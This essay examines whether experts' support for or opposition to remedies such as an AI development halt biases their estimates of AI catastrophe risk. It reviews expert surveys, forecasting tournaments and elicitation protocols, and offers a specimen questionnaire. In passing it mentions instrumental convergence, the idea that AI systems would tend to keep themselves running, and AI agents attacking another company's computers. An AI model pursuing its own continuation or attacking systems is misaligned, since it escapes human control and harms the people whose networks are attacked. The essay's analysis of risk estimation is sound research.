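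Survey respondents reported how well they knew four ideas from the AI safety literature. One was *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

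The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. With 111 respondents, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40. The handful of safety researchers could have produced most or all of the correlation. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Because they study the subject, they could plausibly also have been about two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else. Those two differences alone would create a correlation of about −0.23, even if familiarity were unrelated to concern within each of the other groups. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether they account for it.

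Even if the link holds among academics, it has at least three explanations.

The first is knowledge. Perhaps the arguments are good, and people who understand them become worried. But people who recognise the term "instrumental convergence" have usually met it in writing by people who were already worried, so familiarity also reflects whose work they have read. Similarly, people who know the terms for different strengths of homeopathic remedy probably believe in homeopathy more than most, but their knowledge doesn't show that it works. In the same survey, the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, such as Markov random fields, so a sceptic could just as conveniently say that worry comes from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work.

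The second is selection. Someone who already fears AI is more likely to look up the literature, apply for a safety fellowship and answer an email about catastrophic risk. Since nine out of ten people ignored that email, even a modest difference in willingness to reply could change the results.

The third explanation is attachment. A safety researcher's work matters more if the danger is real, and an engineer can feel better about a product if the danger isn't real. Both have a reason to find arguments for the view that suits them persuasive. Attachment would produce the large gap between the safety and industry groups, but so would the other two explanations.

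In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short descriptions of what AI might do, such as creating many jobs or treating humans as a threat. The experts saw these developments as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. Expertise in AI therefore went with less concern, whereas in Field's survey, knowing more about AI safety went with more. Knowledge alone can't easily explain this difference. Each kind of training may attract people who already lean that way, or may cover only part of the evidence.

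The experts' ratings of low risk and high benefit also fit the affect heuristic. But the experts may be right, and neither Brauner's survey nor Field's compared their judgements with what later happened.

### A test with random assignment that didn't involve remedies

Field's survey did include an experiment in which a computer assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as a baseline because it didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

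Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Field takes the small response as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews, and suggests that people may become defensive when challenged. But only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per group, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. A comparison of the final answers would reliably detect a difference between two readings only if it were at least about 0.85 standard deviations, as large as the biggest effect in Murrie's experiment. Adjusting for people's first answers would lower that threshold, but probably only to about 0.5.

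The readings also varied the warning and not the remedy, so even a clear result would have shown only that arguments can move experts, which nobody disputes. One reply does look like solution aversion. Asked what was most implausible or problematic about the reading, a respondent objected that the United States was copying Europe by restricting AI development while enemy nations were overtaking it. The respondent was complaining about a policy and didn't address whether the danger is real. But this was a fair answer to a question about what was "problematic", and Field published only a selection of the replies.

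A fellowship programme could run a better test of how safety work affects people's estimates. It could ask all applicants for r0 and their views on several remedies, then choose by lottery among those it rates about equally. A year later, someone outside the programme would ask both winners and losers again. Any average difference between the groups beyond chance would come from the fellowship, because any selection before the lottery would have affected both groups alike. Winners' r0 might still rise because of what they had learned. If it rose mainly among those who had come to favour a particular remedy, attachment would be a more likely explanation, though not a certain one. AI companies could run the same test with internships.

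### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, ran a much larger survey in autumn 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The answers are too old to describe what researchers think today, but the survey is still useful because it tested how wording affects experts' answers.

The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another version asked for the probability that human *inability to control* future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome, and the median was 10%. A third version repeated the first with a 100-year limit, and the median was again 5%.

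The first two answers can't both be right. Losing control of AI is one way advances in AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the groups were similar and the broader question should have gotten the higher number. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The medians overstate the difference somewhat, because most people answer in round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. The averages were closer, at about 16% and 19%.

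Question wording matters when looking for bias in expert estimates, because changing a few words can double the median even when nobody has a stake in the answer. If a group campaigning for a halt surveyed its supporters about loss of control, and an industry association asked its members about the effects of AI advances in general, the first group would probably report a higher number even if the two memberships held identical views. Field summarises the survey as finding that roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

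None of these versions specified what respondents should assume about regulation or other safety measures, so the answers are closer to p than to r0.

### General pessimism in the persuasion tournament

The 2022 forecasting tournament whose medians appear earlier was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and most of the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They forecast alone and then in teams, and the organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others.

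AI divided the experts and superforecasters more than any other subject. Their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold (3% against 0.38%). The median AI expert also gave a 12% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. Karger and colleagues report that months of argument produced minimal convergence, which they find puzzling because the participants had a reason to persuade one another.

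The specialists' attachment to their field may not explain the disagreement, because the superforecasters didn't change their estimates much either, and few of them had careers that depended on AI being safe. Unbiased people can also keep disagreeing if each side gives little weight to the other's judgement. A superforecaster may think that AI specialists have little practice at forecasting, while a specialist may think that a good record on elections and wars is weak evidence of skill at predicting the effects of a technology with no precedent. Each could then reasonably stay close to their own estimate after hearing the other's.

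The economist Matt Clancy has pointed out that participants in the tournament who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about catastrophes that seem to have nothing to do with it. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about catastrophes in general. Some people may think civilisation is fragile, while others think it recovers from almost anything. Still others may differ only in how they use numbers, since a person who never gives a probability below 1% will look pessimistic about every rare disaster.

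The pattern works like the asteroid question in the proposed lecture survey. A supporter of a halt to AI development gains nothing by exaggerating the risk of a natural pandemic, because a halt wouldn't prevent one. So if the same people give high estimates for both risks, their support for a halt can't fully explain the estimates. Suppose two forecasters both put extinction from AI at 6%, twice the AI experts' median. One also gives twice the usual figure for every other catastrophe, while the other gives the usual figure. Only the second forecaster's view is unusual for AI in particular, so a search for an AI-specific bias should begin there.

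That comparison has limits. The catastrophes may be less separate than they seem, because someone who expects very capable AI may also expect it to help people design pathogens or to destabilise relations between nuclear powers. Attachment could also be broader than a single remedy. A person who has spent years arguing for more spending on all extreme risks, or for slower technological progress in general, has a stake in many of these estimates, as does an opponent who thinks governments use fear of disaster to justify control. The tournament's comparisons didn't include anyone's attachment to a remedy, so they can't show how much attachment contributed to either side's estimates. General pessimism may explain some of the gap on AI, and the rest could come from knowledge, selection, attachment or a mixture.

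### What researchers have measured

To show that a remedy distorts experts' estimates of AI risk, a study would need to measure AI experts' attachment to the remedy and their r0, and randomly vary the remedy. The table shows which of these each study did.

| Study | Attachment | Estimate | Remedy | Assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murrie and colleagues | Side the expert believed was paying | Offender's risk score | Confinement, the same for everyone | The side |
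| Otzipka and Volbert | Side the expert imagined was paying | Credibility of a statement | None | The side and the method of analysis |
| Neal | Support for the death penalty | None | None | Nothing |
| Dragioti and colleagues | Researcher's role in the therapy | Measured effect on patients | The therapy | Patients, but not researchers' allegiance |
| Field | Profession and preferred timing of AGI, as rough proxies | Agreement with statements about risk, with no probabilities | When to build AGI | A short reading |
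| Brauner and colleagues | None, apart from being an AI expert | Ratings of likelihood, risk and benefit | None | Which scenarios each person rated |
| Grace and colleagues | None in the results above | Probability of extinction | None in the results above | Wording of the question |
| Persuasion tournament | None in the results above | Probability of extinction and catastrophe | None in the results above | No remedy or stake |

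No study in the table has all of them for AI experts. It is therefore an inference from other professions and the public that liking or disliking a remedy changes an AI expert's r0. It is also an inference that the effect would be larger for AI than for subjects with clearer evidence, and that it would influence opponents of a halt in the same way as supporters. Nobody has measured whether safety researchers are more susceptible than people who build AI systems, or whether either group is more susceptible than the public.

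## Asking for a risk estimate separately from the remedy

Governments and companies have to ask AI experts for risk estimates, even though experts' attachment to a preferred remedy may distort those estimates. They can order their questions so that this attachment has less chance to affect the answers and its influence is easier to spot.

Asking for a risk estimate separately from the remedy probably won't eliminate the distortion. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, define motivational biases as those in which the desirability of events, consequences or choices influences a judgement, and they class all of them as hard to correct. In one that closely matches distortion by a preferred remedy, experts shift their probabilities in the direction that favours the option they want. They found only anecdotal evidence of this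 bias in risk analysis, and almost no tests of the techniques that analysts use against motivational bias.

The procedure below therefore borrows from two protocols designed mainly to prevent other errors. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the first, IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. O'Hagan (2019) describes the second, SHELF (the Sheffield protocol), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*.

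| Step | Error it should reduce |
|---|---|
| 1. Record interests and public positions | Hidden attachment, or a panel from one camp |
| 2. Define the harm, the date and the baseline policy | Experts answering different questions |
| 3. Share one evidence file | Selective reading, and reliance on whatever comes to mind |
| 4. Take private estimates of r0 before naming any remedy | Anchoring, deference, and judging the danger by the remedy |
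| 5. Ask for the strongest reasons the estimate is wrong | A one-sided search for arguments |
| 6. Ask for r1 under several remedies, including one the expert dislikes | Exaggerating a favourite remedy or dismissing a disliked one |
| 7. Discuss | Misunderstandings, and evidence that only some experts know |
| 8. Take private revisions | Pressure to agree |
| 9. Report the spread and the reasons | An average that hides disagreement |

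### Before anyone gives a number

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt assume that organisations can avoid obvious conflicts of interest by choosing experts who have no stake in the outcome. That is difficult for AI because few experts are neutral. The organiser can instead recruit people with different stakes and record those stakes on a standard form, as in SHELF. Recording them doesn't correct the estimates, but it lets readers check later whether the estimates follow the stakes. The organiser should look up experts' positions on remedies in their published work, because asking about halts on the first page would bring up a remedy before they have estimated the risk.

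Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, also advise that the people running the exercise preferably be neutral about the decision. If no neutral person is available, two organisers, one from each camp, could check each other's work.

Hemming and colleagues recommend defining each question with details such as time, place and units. They also recommend having at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, review the draft questions. For a question about AI risk, one reviewer should favour a halt and another should oppose it, since each is likely to notice wording that helps the other side.

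The baseline policy is harder to define. A reader raised this problem in a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. For an asteroid, it makes sense to ask how likely extinction is if nobody tries to deflect it. For AI, a world with no safety work is unrealistic, because companies work on making their systems controllable to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions. The reader concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless, but a baseline can include some safety work. The question can specify that laws, treaties and industry-wide agreements stay as they are on a given date, while each company continues to test its own products as it sees fit.

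The two protocols differ on when experts should see the evidence file. In SHELF, experts get it before they estimate anything, because people otherwise rely on recent evidence and on their own work. In IDEA, they get background information only after their first estimates, because they may anchor on numbers in it, even irrelevant ones. For AI risk, the file should probably come first, since experts on opposite sides have often spent years reading different things. The organiser can reduce anchoring by leaving out other people's estimates of the risk. The file should also leave out remedies, which a second file can cover at step 6. Experts from every camp should be able to add evidence to both files.

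### The first estimate

The order of questions can affect the answers. Over four years, O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on his training courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. He chose the order at random. On average, people who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both.

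A question about a halt could similarly affect a later answer about r0. The experiment supports asking about r0 first only indirectly, because it tested anchoring on a number and involved no attachment to a remedy. Some experts may think of a halt anyway, but asking in this order takes no extra effort and gives the organiser an r0 to compare with later answers.

Experts should answer privately because junior people may defer to senior ones, and a forceful speaker can dominate a group. Under the IDEA protocol, experts estimate the lowest realistic probability of a one-off event, then the highest, and then give their best guess. This order is meant to make them consider the evidence at both extremes before they settle on a figure. Hanea and colleagues call this a sensible intuition that researchers haven't tested enough. They recommend using only the best guess in calculations, because limits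 on the probability of a one-off event have no strict meaning.

Experts should write their own numbers instead of choosing from ranges. O'Hagan asked people on one course how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. On average, they gave "less than 60" a probability of 7.7% when the form listed it as one category, and a total of 10.4% when the form split it in two. The sample was small, but the result fits older findings that people spread their probabilities across whatever categories they see.

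The next step, asking experts why they might be wrong, is better supported by evidence. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite work by Chapman and Johnson, who found that people anchored less when prompted to think of reasons against the anchor. A 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston is more relevant to experts' attachment to a remedy. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. People told to be fair and unbiased still judged the evidence in favour of their own side. The bias largely disappeared among people told to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

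An expert should explain both why their estimate might be far too high and why it might be far too low. An expert who wants to protect their estimate can still give weak reasons, so the organiser can show the reasons to an expert from the other camp and ask whether stronger ones exist.

Paying experts for accuracy is a weaker safeguard. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report mixed evidence for scoring rules, which reward forecasters for giving probabilities close to what happens, because these rules barely penalise wrong predictions. Under the Brier score, where the penalty for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 to 1, an expert who believes the risk is 3% but reports 6% increases their expected penalty by only 0.0009. If the risk is human extinction, experts also could not collect a reward for predicting it correctly.

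### Why "the risk if a pause happens" is not the effect of a pause

Even an unbiased expert's correct answer to "What is the risk if a pause happens?" can mislead people about whether a pause would help. This is the obvious question for the organiser to ask when turning to remedies.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or mild. In the dangerous worlds, the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a pause in AI development and 15% with one. In the mild worlds, it is 2% without a pause and 1% with one. Governments see more warning signs in dangerous worlds, so they pause in 60% of those and only 10% of mild ones. The table shows the expected outcomes in 2,000 such worlds.

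| | Dangerous worlds | Mild worlds | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause happens | 600 | 100 | 90 + 1 = 91 | 13% |
| No pause happens | 400 | 900 | 120 + 18 = 138 | 10.6% |

A pause halves the risk in both dangerous and less dangerous worlds. Yet it appears to make things worse, because the risk is 13% if a pause happens and about 10.6% if it doesn't. This comparison is misleading because pauses happen more often in dangerous worlds, which make up 86% of the worlds with a pause and 31% of those without one. Similarly, people who take heart medicine may die of heart disease more often than people who don't, even if the medicine works.

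To find the effect of a pause, we have to compare the same worlds with and without it. If none of the 2,000 worlds had a pause, 320 would end in catastrophe, so r0 is 16%. If all of them had one, 160 would, so r1 is 8%. Someone deciding whether to impose a pause needs these two figures.

The same mistake can exaggerate the benefit of a pause. Suppose governments paused in 10% of dangerous worlds and 60% of mild ones, perhaps because countries that cooperate well find it easier both to control AI and to agree on a pause. The risk would be 3% with a pause and about 21% without one. Comparing those two figures would make a pause that halves the risk appear to cut it by about 86%.

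This also limits when the earlier formula for a headline figure, p = q × r1 + (1 − q) × r0, can be used. In the original example, the overall risk is about 11.5%, but the formula gives 13.2% with an r0 of 16% and an r1 of 8%. Those figures give the correct overall risk only if a pause is equally likely in dangerous and mild worlds.

### Asking about a remedy as an imposed change

A better question tells the expert that the remedy arrives for reasons unrelated to the danger. An imaginary lottery makes this clear:

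> Suppose a lottery selects a pause that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The lottery has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, and everything before that date is the same as it would have been without the pause. What is the probability of the catastrophe?

The expert should count all the effects of the pause, including secret projects or a race when it ends, and ignore only what a real decision to pause would reveal about the danger. The same rule applies to the baseline question. Otherwise, an expert might take the absence of new laws as a sign that governments had seen nothing alarming, and answer 10.6% instead of 16%.

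Every expert should answer questions about the same list of remedies, in random order, including at least one remedy they dislike. An expert who opposes a halt may have good reasons to think it would achieve nothing. If the same expert expects a favourite remedy to remove most of the risk, the organiser can ask whether the objections to a halt, such as evasion by other countries, also apply to that remedy. The organiser should likewise ask supporters of a halt whether their objections to other remedies also apply to a halt. The evidence for this step is indirect and comes from the affect heuristic experiments described earlier.

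### Discussion, revision and reporting

Experts in an IDEA discussion compare evidence and find out whether they understood the question in the same way, but they don't have to agree. Hemming and colleagues describe a panel that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts put it at 0.5 or lower, but the remaining estimate was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

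Discussion may do less to correct experts' attachment to a remedy. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt warn that groups can become more extreme as they talk, which can strengthen the biases their members share, so the panel needs people from more than one camp. They recommend a method from a study of nuclear power plant risks, in which experts first discussed their approaches without revealing their probabilities. Each expert then gave estimates alone, saw the others' results, discussed the disagreements and could revise the estimates. For AI risk, the facilitator should also stop experts from treating an argument as stronger just because several people repeat it.

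Experts should revise both r0 and r1 in private and give a reason for each change. The final report should show every expert's estimates under a code name, with their reasons and broad type of stake, alongside any average. Readers need the individual estimates because an average can be far from all of them, as when half the panel says 1%, half says 30%, and the average is 15.5%.

Researchers have tested these protocols mainly on questions whose answers they could check. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, for example, 76 participants in eight groups made estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Neither O'Hagan nor Hanea and colleagues could say which of the leading protocols works best, because nobody had compared them in a large enough experiment. There is even less reason to assume that these protocols remove the influence of a preferred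 remedy.

### A specimen questionnaire

The organiser should collect Part A before anyone sees Part B.

**Part A**

The event is that, before 1 January 2050, AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of the people then alive, within five years or less. Deaths from accidents, deliberate misuse and loss of human control all count.

In the baseline scenario, there are no new AI laws, treaties or industry-wide agreements after 1 January 2027 because of the result of a lottery unrelated to the danger. Laws passed before then take effect as planned, and each company makes its own decisions about safety.

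1. What is the lowest realistic probability of the event? The highest? Your best guess?
2. What are your main reasons?
3. Suppose your best guess is far too high. What is the most likely explanation? What if it is far too low?
4. What is your best guess now?

**Part B**

The remedies are (a) a halt to training more capable AI systems, (b) a licensing law, (c) industry-wide safety standards, and (d) public funding for open models that find and fix security flaws. A separate sheet describes each one.

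5. Suppose the lottery had selected remedy (a) alone, to take effect on 1 January 2027, with everything else in the baseline unchanged. What is the probability of the event? Answer again for (b), (c) and (d).
6. How would each remedy change the probability? What could make it fail or backfire?
7. Would you now change your answer to question 4? If so, what have you learned about the danger?

**Part C, after the discussion**

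8. Please answer questions 4 and 5 again, and explain any change.
9. How strongly do you support or oppose each remedy?

Several patterns in the answers suggest that something has gone wrong.

An expert may assume an unstated remedy when estimating the baseline risk. Suppose an expert puts r0 at 4% and explains that governments would halt development after the first serious accident. The 4% already includes the effect of a halt, so a halt in Part B will seem to achieve little. The organiser should restate the baseline conditions and ask for r0 again. The opposite mistake is to assume that companies would abandon safety work they already do, which makes every remedy look better.

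An expert may also revise the baseline risk estimate, r0, only after seeing the remedies. The remedy described earlier is worth adopting only if the baseline risk is above 2.5%, so the decision changes if a supporter moves from 2% in Part A to 3% in Part B, or an opponent moves from 3% to 2%. The revision may be reasonable if the second file contained a new fact about the danger, which the expert should identify in answering question 7. If the expert can't name one, the organiser should report both figures.

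Identical reasons for r0 and r1 are another warning sign. "Nobody will be able to control advanced AI" is a reason for a high r0, but it doesn't explain how a halt would change the risk. A reason for r1 should mention an effect of the remedy, such as slowing research or driving it into secret laboratories. An expert who repeats a reason may be relying on one overall feeling, but may also be tired or think that the remedy does nothing, so the organiser should ask why.

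Finally, r1 may be higher than r0. That is a reasonable answer if the expert thinks the remedy would backfire and explains how. Otherwise, the expert may have taken the remedy's adoption as evidence that the danger is greater.

### Should anyone ask for probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use estimates of AI extinction risk at all, however carefully someone collects them. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with comparable past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no theory like the physics of asteroids. A track record doesn't help much either, because ordinary forecasts can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who are equally good except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart reliably would take about a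 hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The argument about track records is strong, and the procedure above doesn't answer it, because asking separate questions can show how an expert reached a number but not whether the number is right.

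But people who refuse to give numbers still make the judgements behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. This implies that r0 is too low to justify restrictions and r1 is higher than r0. Another reader asked in a comment how they could be confident of this if the risk is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor promise to defend the claim in a later essay, and they prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, which reduces the need for an estimate. The reader replied that policies should also help if the risk is high.

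Their view of the burden of proof could also let attachment to a remedy bias their risk estimate. They discuss reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk but set aside reasons for underestimates, partly because they find them less persuasive and mainly because they think people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates. That principle is defensible for choosing policy, but using it to estimate the risk means checking for errors in only one direction. Someone who requires AI companies to prove that their systems are safe, and looks only for reasons why the risk might be underestimated, has the same problem in reverse.

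Numbers also make disagreements easier to see. Hemming and colleagues favour them partly because words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people also interpret the same number very differently. They cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. But if she had called herself an optimist without giving the number, nobody would have known that she thought the risk was so high. An organiser also couldn't detect a change in r0 from 2% to 3% if the expert said "a real possibility" both times.

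As a compromise, Lohn (2026) proposes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. He illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has one. But only one side in six definitely has a star, so your *Belief* in a star is 1/6. Four sides could have one, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6. The two numbers differ because you don't know what is on the other three sides.

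This distinction is useful for AI because two experts can both estimate a 25% chance of catastrophe based on very different amounts of evidence. One may think the evidence is nearly complete and supports that figure. The other may have almost no evidence, and the little there is points three to one against catastrophe. They might want very different things from a remedy, and the second would have more reason to fund research before choosing one.

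Attachment to a remedy can still distort the answers experts give under Lohn's method, though. He acknowledges that getting accurate answers from experts is still difficult, and an expert who favours or opposes a remedy can exaggerate the strength of evidence as easily as a probability. The method also gives the analyst new choices. Suppose an expert is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain that there won't be one. An analyst who considers the expert 30% reliable would reduce both figures and treat the rest as ignorance. Belief in catastrophe would then be 6% and its Plausibility 76%. A supporter of a halt could correctly quote the 76%, and an opponent could correctly quote the 6%.

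Combining experts' estimates gives the analyst even more choices. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the analyst counts the rest of their confidence as ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the analyst counts it as confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is about 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn calls this range of possible results an important shortcoming. The analyst can limit the influence of attachment to a remedy by choosing the reliability figures and the formula before seeing any estimates, and publishing the results of the alternatives too.

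## Weighing the estimate of an expert who advocates a remedy

Most readers can't give an expert a questionnaire, so they have to decide how much to trust an estimate they find in an interview, essay or post, often from someone campaigning for a remedy.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make an argument wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Jensen Huang, then head of the chip-maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. If he was right, that explains why the companies raised the subject, but it isn't evidence of whether AI systems can break into computer networks. People can find that out by looking at what the systems have done.

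Motive does matter when readers can't check the argument and have to take the expert's word for it. The weight of the expert's statement then depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the statement is if the risk is high than if it is low. If the expert would give the same warning either way, even a sincere warning gives no evidence about the risk.

### How much an expert's word adds

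Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high enough to justify a halt. An independent expert would warn of danger with a probability of 0.9 if the risk is that high and 0.2 if it is not, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. The warning therefore raises the reader's odds from 1:9 to 4.5:9, which is a probability of 33%.

A campaigner for a halt would have a 99% chance of warning if the risk is high, but also a 60% chance if it is low. Her warning is therefore only 1.65 times as likely if the risk is high, and it raises the reader's probability of a high risk from 10% to about 15.5%.

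The same reasoning applies in reverse to an expert who is enthusiastic about fast development. Suppose the probability that he would reassure people is 0.99 if the risk is low and 0.6 if it is high. The table shows how each expert's statement changes the reader's 10% estimate. All the probabilities are invented.

| Expert | Statement | Probability if risk is high | Probability if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
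|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Warns | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 33% |
| Campaigner for a halt | Warns | 0.99 | 0.6 | 1.65 | 15.5% |
| Enthusiast for fast development | Warns | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40 | 82% |
| Independent | Reassures | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 1.4% |
| Campaigner for a halt | Reassures | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.3% |
| Enthusiast for fast development | Reassures | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 6.3% |

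When an expert who advocates a remedy gives the risk estimate everyone expected, readers barely change their own. But if the estimate weakens the case for that remedy, readers change theirs more than they would for an independent expert.

Those large effects depend on the assumed 1% chance that attached experts speak against their position when it is correct. If the chance is 5%, the enthusiast's warning has a ratio of 8 instead of 40, and raises the reader's estimate to 47% instead of 82%. Nobody has measured this chance for AI experts. Readers should also check that the statement goes against the speaker's position. A campaigner who says that today's models are safe concedes very little if her case for a halt is about future models.

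The campaigner's warning is still more likely if the risk is high than if it is low, so it should raise the reader's estimate a little. Treating a warning from a distrusted group as a sign that there is no danger, as some people do, would make sense only if the group were more likely to warn when the risk was low. It is fairer to judge the quality of the group's evidence. If well-funded advocates have searched for years and can show only weak evidence, stronger evidence may not exist. The same applies to people who have spent years trying to show that AI is safe.

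Readers should not count advocates who share sources as independent evidence. If five experts independently studied different evidence and all warned of the risk, a reader who started at 10% could multiply the odds by 4.5 five times and reach 99.5%. If all five were repeating one report's conclusion, the reader should multiply only once and stay near 33%. Reassurance from five enthusiasts would lower the reader's 10% to 0.9% if they had reached their views separately, but only to about 6.3% if they had relied on a single source. A long list of signatures is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each person has seen that the others haven't.

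### Four checks and how they can mislead

A reader should first separate the evidence that anyone can check from the estimate that the expert builds on it. "AI agents attacked another company's computers in July" is a claim about a recorded event, while "So there is a 30% chance of catastrophe" is a judgement, and only the judgement needs to be discounted for the expert's attachment to a remedy. But accurate facts can still be a biased selection, like the points that the forensic assessors in Otzipka and Volbert's experiment chose to emphasise, so it helps to find out what a competent opponent would add. Checking the evidence this way also gives more weight to dangers that have already left a record, and a reader in 1944 who counted only recorded events would have put the risk of nuclear war at zero.

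The next check is whether the estimate would stand if the remedy were unavailable. Suppose one major country permanently refuses to join a halt, and everyone accepts that there won't be one. That news alone shouldn't change the campaigner's r0, which already describes a world without a halt. It shouldn't change an opponent's r0 either, even though he no longer has a halt to argue against. Anyone can say their estimate would stay the same, so what people did after a real defeat is better evidence than their answer to a hypothetical question. Even then, a change can be innocent if the published figure is p rather than r0.

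Another test is to swap the remedy. Someone who cites the July attack as a reason for a halt could ask whether it would seem as alarming if the proposed response were to release all models openly, so that more people could find their flaws. Someone who dismisses the attack when it appears in an argument for licensing could ask whether it would seem more serious in an argument for public spending on AI for cyber-defence. Readers can also test themselves by imagining that the same expert, with the same evidence, wanted the remedy that they, the readers, prefer. The swap misleads when the two remedies suit different dangers. Poor security at one company is a good reason for security standards but a weak one for a worldwide halt, so an expert who responds differently to the two proposals may only be matching the remedy to the problem. The question should therefore be about r0, since judgments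 of a remedy's merits ought to change when the remedy does.

Finally, readers can look for dated predictions, revisions and *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change the expert's estimate or choice of remedy. Events can prove a dated prediction wrong, but experts can choose predictions that are easy or have little to do with catastrophe. Revisions are also ambiguous, because an expert may change an estimate to follow friends, or never change it because they have seen nothing surprising.

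### An adversarial collaboration about AI risk

After running the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute began a follow-up project to find cruxes on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an *adversarial collaboration*. In this method, people who disagree show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

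The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, all of whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this group.

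The two groups worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for about an hour's work each.

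The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave policy responses as their reason, so the sceptics' arguments may not account for the whole change. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously. One person went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking about regulation, which they said their original estimate had mostly left out. In the terms used earlier, q had risen, so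 p fell, and the fall from 25% to 20% was not entirely a change in r0.

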